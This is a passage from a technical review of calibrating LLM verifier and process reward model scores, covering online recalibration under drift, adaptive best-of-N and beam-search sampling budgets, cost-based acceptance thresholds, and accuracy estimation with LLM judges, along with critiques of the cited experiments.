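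One of Gupta and Ramdas's simulations has exactly the drift that the base-rate formula describes. The score distributions for positive and negative cases stay fixed, while the base rate falls from 95% to 5% over 6,000 cases. The classifier is trained on the first 1,000 cases, where the base rate averages about 87%. By the end, its log-odds are too high by about 4.9, so when it predicts 0.90, the true probability is about 0.06. The online map followed the change closely.

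In another simulation, the inputs moved so far from the training data that the classifier's predictions were reversed. The online map adapted with a negative slope, which made the probabilities accurate again. In a verifier, a negative slope would also reverse the ranking of outputs, so an engineer would want an alert before the slope became negative.

The method has a guarantee for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary. If all raw probabilities lie between 0.01 and 0.99, its total log loss over $T$ cases exceeds that of the best fixed Platt map with $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\le B$ by at most

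$$2\,(e^B+10B)\ln T + 1.$$

For $B=2$ and $T=10{,}000$, this is about 0.05 per case. But when the base rate falls from 95% to 5%, every fixed map does badly, so matching the best one guarantees little. The good results under drift are therefore mostly an empirical finding.

Gupta and Ramdas sorted four real datasets by a variable such as age to create drift. On these datasets, the online map had a lower calibration error than a map fitted once, and refitting at regular intervals did almost as well as the online map. In some of the simulations, regular refitting did much worse, perhaps because each refit used all the labels so far, including the oldest. For a verifier, scheduled refits on recent labels may be enough.

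The lowest error in all their experiments came from an extra step that groups the online map's outputs into ten bins and replaces each output with the success rate so far in its bin. This resembles histogram binning, so it also creates ties. A randomized version has a guarantee on the calibration error itself, but with ten bins the guarantee is only that the error is at most 0.25 after 10,000 cases and 0.07 after a million.

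Frequent refitting requires a steady supply of labels. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) refits a small logistic model for every question, using 16 complete solutions. This is practical because the model predicts whether the current answer in an unfinished solution will change, and the complete solutions provide labels for that without requiring the correct answer.

Labels for correctness usually require a person or a trusted checker, and systems often send only low-scoring answers for review. The recalibration data then gets no new labels for high-scoring answers, even though the system acts on them without review. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also review a fraction of the high-confidence answers to detect drift and provide data for retraining.

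## What calibrated scores are used for

Calibration matters when a system compares a score with a fixed number or uses it in a formula. Plain best-of-N only picks the answer with the highest score, so recalibrating with an increasing map can't improve it. But a program that decides how many answers to sample, or whether to send an answer to a person, relies on the value of the score, and a wrong value reduces accuracy or wastes money.

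### How many samples to draw

Suppose a policy solves a question with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. For the samples to contain a correct answer with probability at least $C$, we need $(1-p)^N \le 1-C$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(1-p)$, which is negative, gives

$$N \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $C = 0.99$, rounded up:

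| Success probability p | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples needed | 1 | 2 | 7 | 17 | 44 | 459 |

Park and colleagues apply this formula to the score that a process reward model (PRM) gives the question before the policy has written any steps. If the score is 0.5 but the true probability is 0.1, the system draws 7 samples instead of 44, and the chance that at least one is correct is 52% instead of 99%. If the score is 0.1 but the true probability is 0.5, the system draws 37 more samples than it needs but loses no accuracy.

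The formula assumes independent samples and a perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one. Separate attempts at one question are independent once we know that question's $p$, but a PRM may give the same score to questions with very different values of $p$. Suppose half of them have $p = 0.9$ and half have $p = 0.02$. The calibrated score is 0.46, so the formula gives 8 samples. Eight samples almost always include a correct answer to an easy question, but they include one for a hard question only 15% of the time, so the overall chance is 57%. Because a calibrated mean is not enough for this formula, Park and colleagues use the predicted 10% quantile.

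Their Theorem 1 states what this achieves. If the budget comes from the predicted β quantile, the chance of success is at least

$$C\,(1-\tilde\beta), \qquad \tilde\beta \ge \beta,$$

where $\tilde\beta$ depends on the held-out data. The true $p$ is at least the predicted quantile with probability $1-\tilde\beta$ or more, and the budget is then large enough to succeed with probability $C$. With $C = 0.99$ and $\tilde\beta = 0.1$, the bound is 89%. If the quantiles are poor and $\tilde\beta$ is 0.25, it is 74%.

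This guarantee, like the one for the quantiles, holds only on average over questions from the same source. It also assumes a perfect selector and no limit on the budget. In their experiments, Park and colleagues use a real PRM to select answers and stop at 64 samples, which is too few for any question with $p$ below about 0.07.

### Best-of-64 with adaptive budgets

In the main experiment, Park and colleagues set $C = 0.99$ and used the Qwen PRM's raw scores to choose among the samples. Only the source of the budget changed. The results on MATH500 were:

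| Policy | One attempt | Always 64 samples | Budget from raw scores | Budget from calibrated scores | Share of the 64 samples used (calibrated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 34% |
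| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |

Raw scores led to an average of 1.04 samples per question, which removed nearly all the benefit of best-of-64. A question gets a single sample only if its score is at least 0.99, so at least 96% of the questions scored that high before the policy had started answering. These budgets were also the same for all six policies, because the PRM scored only the question. Calibrated budgets saved between a third and three quarters of the samples and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

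This is good evidence that the Qwen PRM's raw scores are useless for setting budgets. It is weaker evidence that varying the budget between questions helps, because the baseline draws a large number of samples, 64, for every question. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a fairer baseline would draw 15 samples for every question, which matches the average under the varying budget. Park and colleagues say that they don't aim to outperform every existing method, and that their rule saves the user from choosing a fixed number of samples that may not suit harder questions. The rule did draw about four times as many samples for the hardest MATH500 level as for the easiest.

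Their results with another PRM, Math-Shepherd, make the case for calibration look weaker. Its raw scores for bare questions were lower and led to about 5.5 samples per question. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B as the policy, this gave 75.2% accuracy, while calibrated budgets averaged 7.8 samples and gave 74.1%. Raw budgets also used fewer samples and gave higher accuracy for Qwen-2.5-7B. Calibrated budgets gave higher accuracy for the other four policies, but used three to seven times as many samples. So the severe failure in the table comes from one PRM's extreme scores, and milder overconfidence may do little harm.

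On AIME, the calibrated budgets with the Qwen PRM were 91% to 100% of the maximum, so they saved little. The accuracy figures are too noisy to interpret. R1-Qwen-7B fell from 26.7% with 64 samples to 18.0% with 96% of that budget, while Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 11.7% to 18.9% with 91%. Such small cuts are unlikely to have such large effects. The test set has only 60 problems, and the results for 64 samples appear to come from a single run, since each corresponds to a whole number of correct answers.

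The formula also allocates the most samples to questions that the policy can almost never solve. Llama-3.2-1B used all 64 samples on every AIME problem and solved about one in 60. Park and colleagues note that a system could instead decline such questions or pass them to a stronger model.

A rule based on costs does this automatically. The $N$th sample is the first correct one with probability $p(1-p)^{N-1}$. With a perfect selector, it is therefore worth drawing only if that probability times the value of a correct answer exceeds the cost of a sample. If a sample costs 1% of that value, the rule draws 6 samples at $p = 0.5$, 22 at $p = 0.1$ and none at $p = 0.005$. This rule depends even more on calibration at the low end, where a score of 0.02 instead of 0.005 raises the budget from 0 to 35 samples.

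### Beam search

Beam search extends several partial solutions at once and drops the weakest at each step. Park and colleagues sampled 8 continuations of each of 8 partial solutions and kept the 8 best of the resulting 64.

They tested two ways to save computation. The first varies the number of continuations, based on the weakest of the 8 partial solutions. If its 10% quantile is 0.2, the formula gives 21 samples in total, so each partial solution gets 3 continuations instead of 8. The second varies how many partial solutions are kept. If the best one has a 10% quantile of 0.5, the formula gives 7 samples, so keeping only that one, with 8 continuations, is enough.

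On MATH500, varying the number of continuations used 37% to 99% of the full search's computation, and accuracy stayed within about one point of the full search or exceeded it. Varying the number of survivors used 33% to 90% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.2 points. For R1-Llama-8B, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.4% when the search used 40% of the computation. A 15-point rise on 500 problems is hard to explain by chance alone. Either more search hurt this policy, perhaps because the PRM kept choosing bad steps, or something was wrong with the full search.

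Each result comes from a single run because the experiments were slow, and the search pruned solutions only every five steps. Park and colleagues also didn't test beam search with budgets set from raw scores, so the savings show that adaptive budgets can work there, but not how much calibration contributed.

### Budgets from a whole distribution

Ma and colleagues replace the single quantile with the whole predicted distribution. They take $M$ evenly spaced quantiles $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_M$ and choose the smallest $N$ for which

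$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[1-(1-\hat p_m)^N\Big] \ge C.$$

In the earlier group, success probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 are equally common. With $C = 0.9$, the simple formula gives 3 samples for the mean probability of 0.54, but 3 samples contain a correct answer only 77% of the time across the group. For the lowest probability, 0.1, it gives 22. The averaged rule gives 8, the smallest number that reaches 90% for the group as a whole. If more than a fraction $1-C$ of the predicted distribution lies at zero, no number of samples is enough, and the question gets the maximum number of samples.

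Ma and colleagues varied $C$ from 0.5 to 0.999 and plotted accuracy against the average budget. With raw scores, the budget barely changed and accuracy stayed flat, but with their transport map, the budget varied widely and accuracy rose steadily as it increased. On MATH500, R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B came close to their best accuracy with about 10% of the maximum budget.

The useful comparison is between the heights of the two curves at the same average budget, because a rising curve alone doesn't show that the samples went to the right questions. Giving every question the same budget and raising it from 1 to 64 would usually produce a rising curve too. The main comparison includes only raw and transport scores.

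Qiao and colleagues compared PRMs with a maximum of 16 samples, using each PRM's own scores both to set the budget and to choose the answer. The accuracies, averaged over four benchmarks, were:

| Policy and PRM | Always 16 samples | Adaptive budget |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, standard PRM | 55.0% | 54.9% |
| InternVL3-8B, BetaPRM | 55.7% | 55.4% |
| InternVL3-8B, BayesianPRM | 56.5% | 56.1% |
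| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard PRM | 52.2% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, BetaPRM | 52.4% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, BayesianPRM | 53.1% | 52.6% |

BayesianPRM is the best calibrated of the three, but it was already ahead with a fixed budget, where its advantage must come from ranking answers better. If calibration helped further, its lead over the standard PRM should grow with adaptive budgets. The lead shrank from 1.5 to 1.1 points with InternVL3-8B and grew from 0.8 to 0.9 with Qwen3-VL-8B. Single-benchmark results varied by about half a point to one point between training runs, so neither change is strong evidence. The accuracy tables don't list how many samples each method used, and better calibration would be most likely to help by saving samples.

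### When to accept an answer

A threshold is a simpler use of a calibrated score. Suppose an accepted error costs $c_e$ and a human review costs $c_r$. Accepting an answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_e$, so accepting is cheaper than review when

$$p > 1-\frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

If an error costs \$40 and a review costs \$2, the threshold is 0.95. If reviewers get 2% of answers wrong, the threshold drops to 0.93. The formula also gives the threshold for abstaining, with $c_r$ as the cost of giving no answer.

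Overconfidence makes such a rule expensive. In the earlier Platt scaling example, only 60% of the answers that the verifier scored 0.95 were correct. Accepting them would cost \$16 each on average, eight times as much as reviewing them.

Calibration is useful when the costs of errors vary. A wrong entry in a patient record may cost a thousand times as much as a mislabelled support ticket, and the same calibrated score can be used for both, with a different threshold for each. The charity in Zadrozny and Elkan's work needed calibrated probabilities for the same reason. If the costs never change, an engineer with labelled answers can do just as well by picking the raw score above which accepting is worthwhile, because an increasing calibration map doesn't change which sets of answers a threshold can select.

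### How much work a threshold automates

Alves and Vermeersch measured how many of a small model's answers a system could accept without review. For each scorer, they chose the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers reached a target accuracy. Accepting every answer gave an accuracy of 81%.

| Scorer | Accepted at 90% target | Accepted at 95% target | Accepted at 97% target |
|---|---|---|---|
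| Classifier on hidden states | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Random forest on the text | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Average token probability | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya, a model built to answer yes-or-no questions with a probability | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| The same small model as judge | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| The model's stated confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Platt scaling reduced every scorer's ECE to 0.02 or less, but the share that could be automated at the 95% target still ranged from 0% to 62% across scorers. Calibration lets a user read the threshold as a probability, but how much can be automated depends on how well the scorer separates right answers from wrong ones.

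When the hidden-state classifier was used at the 95% target, 43% of the answers left for review were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewers saw answers that were more likely to be wrong. On six other datasets, the classifier could automate only 20.7% at the same target, even with a threshold chosen on those datasets, and no other scorer exceeded 0.4%.

Unlike a cost-based threshold, an average accuracy target can accept answers that would cost less to review. With the costs above, reviewing an answer costs \$2. At the 95% target, accepted answers also cost \$2 each on average, because 5% of them are wrong, so automating 62% of the work saves nothing. At the 97% target, the system accepts fewer answers, but the average cost falls to about \$1.70. The extra answers accepted at the lower target are only about 92% correct, so each costs \$3.30 in expected errors. A threshold of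 0.95 on a calibrated score would reject them, but they meet the average target because the other accepted answers are more accurate.

### Thresholds with a certificate

A threshold chosen on a small sample can miss its target by chance. Shen therefore counts the errors among the accepted held-out answers and computes the highest true error rate compatible with that count at 95% confidence (the Clopper–Pearson bound). Even with no errors, certifying an error rate below 5% takes at least 59 accepted answers. Trying several thresholds requires a stricter bound, and with ten thresholds the minimum rises to 104 accepted answers.

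With 200 labelled questions for each combination of model and task, Shen could certify an error rate below 20% for only three of the 22 combinations, and below 10% for none. On the test questions, the three certified thresholds gave error rates of 8.1%, 10.8% and 14.2%, all below 20%. Shen could not certify an error rate below 10% for Qwen-2.5-14B on the ARC science questions, even though it answered 92% of them correctly. The certification applies only to new questions from the same source as the labelled ones.

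Shen also tested whether calibration lets a threshold chosen on one task work on another. Thresholds chosen on ARC to keep the error rate below 20% exceeded that limit on TruthfulQA for all five models, by 1 to 31 percentage points. Separate temperature scaling for each task cut the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points to 0.9, partly by accepting far fewer answers. Llama3.1-8B was still about 30 points over the limit, and for Gemma3-4B the threshold no longer accepted any answers. Shen attributes the Llama3.1-8B result to stated confidence that barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling can't improve that separation because it doesn't change how answers rank by confidence.

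### Estimating a system's accuracy

Calibrated scores also help to estimate a system's overall accuracy. If the scores are calibrated on the system's answers, their average equals the fraction of answers that are correct, so a developer could estimate accuracy by scoring thousands of answers without labelling them all.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats the case of a judge that only answers yes or no. Let $q_1$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and $\theta$ the true accuracy. The judge then accepts a fraction $\hat p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$ of all answers. Solving for $\theta$ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

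$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

The published figures of Alves and Vermeersch make it possible to test this formula on real judgments. Their judge accepted 94% of correct answers and rejected 40% of wrong ones on the original data. On the six new datasets it accepted about 82% of all answers, which the formula corrects to 66%. The true accuracy was 65%. The same calculation for the other scorers, counting a score above 0.5 as acceptance, gives much less reassuring results:

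| Scorer | Correct answers accepted, original data → new data | All new answers accepted | Corrected estimate (true value 65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 94% → 93% | 82% | 66% |
| Average token probability | 87% → 85% | 73% | 67% |
| Classifier on hidden states | 76% → 63% | 47% | 50% |
| Laya | 97% → 89% | 81% | 40% |
| Random forest on the text | 76% → 89% | 77% | 101% |

Rounding in the published figures could move these estimates by a few points, but not enough to make the last three accurate. As with the earlier base-rate estimate for the hidden-state classifier, the formula works only if the scorer accepts the same share of correct answers, and the same share of wrong ones, on the new data as on the original data. The judge happened to do so, although it was nearly useless for automating work.

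*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about the same problem when developers use one set of calibration labels for several models, and finds that small calibration sets make the corrected estimates unstable. For this judge, the denominator is only 0.34, so the formula nearly triples any error in the numerator. Measuring $q_1$ on 100 correct answers and $q_0$ on 100 wrong ones would give the corrected estimate a standard error of about 6.7 points, compared with 3.4 points from labelling 200 of the new system's answers directly. The correction saves labels only if the developer can reuse the calibration labels for many systems, but the shares are most likely to change in that case.

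*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) addresses this risk with an audit. It fits an isotonic map from judge scores to a small set of trusted labels, with answer length as an optional extra input. For each new system, it checks whether the map's errors average zero on a few labelled answers. If the map predicts an average 70% chance of correctness for 100 such answers and only 58 are correct, the gap is more than twice its standard error, and the map probably doesn't hold for that system.

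The developer can also use those labels to correct the estimate, by averaging the mapped scores over all answers and adding the average of label minus mapped score over the labelled ones. If the labelled answers are a random sample, the corrected estimate is right on average even if the map is wrong. With $n$ labels and a calibrated map, its variance is roughly the Brier score divided by $n$, compared with $\theta(1-\theta)/n$ for an estimate from the labels alone. On Alves and Vermeersch's original data, the hidden-state classifier had a Brier score of 0.09 after Platt scaling, and $\theta(1-\theta)$ was 0.154, so the corrected estimate with 200 labels would be about as precise as using 340 labels alone. With the judge's Brier score of 0.13, it would be only about as precise as using 240.
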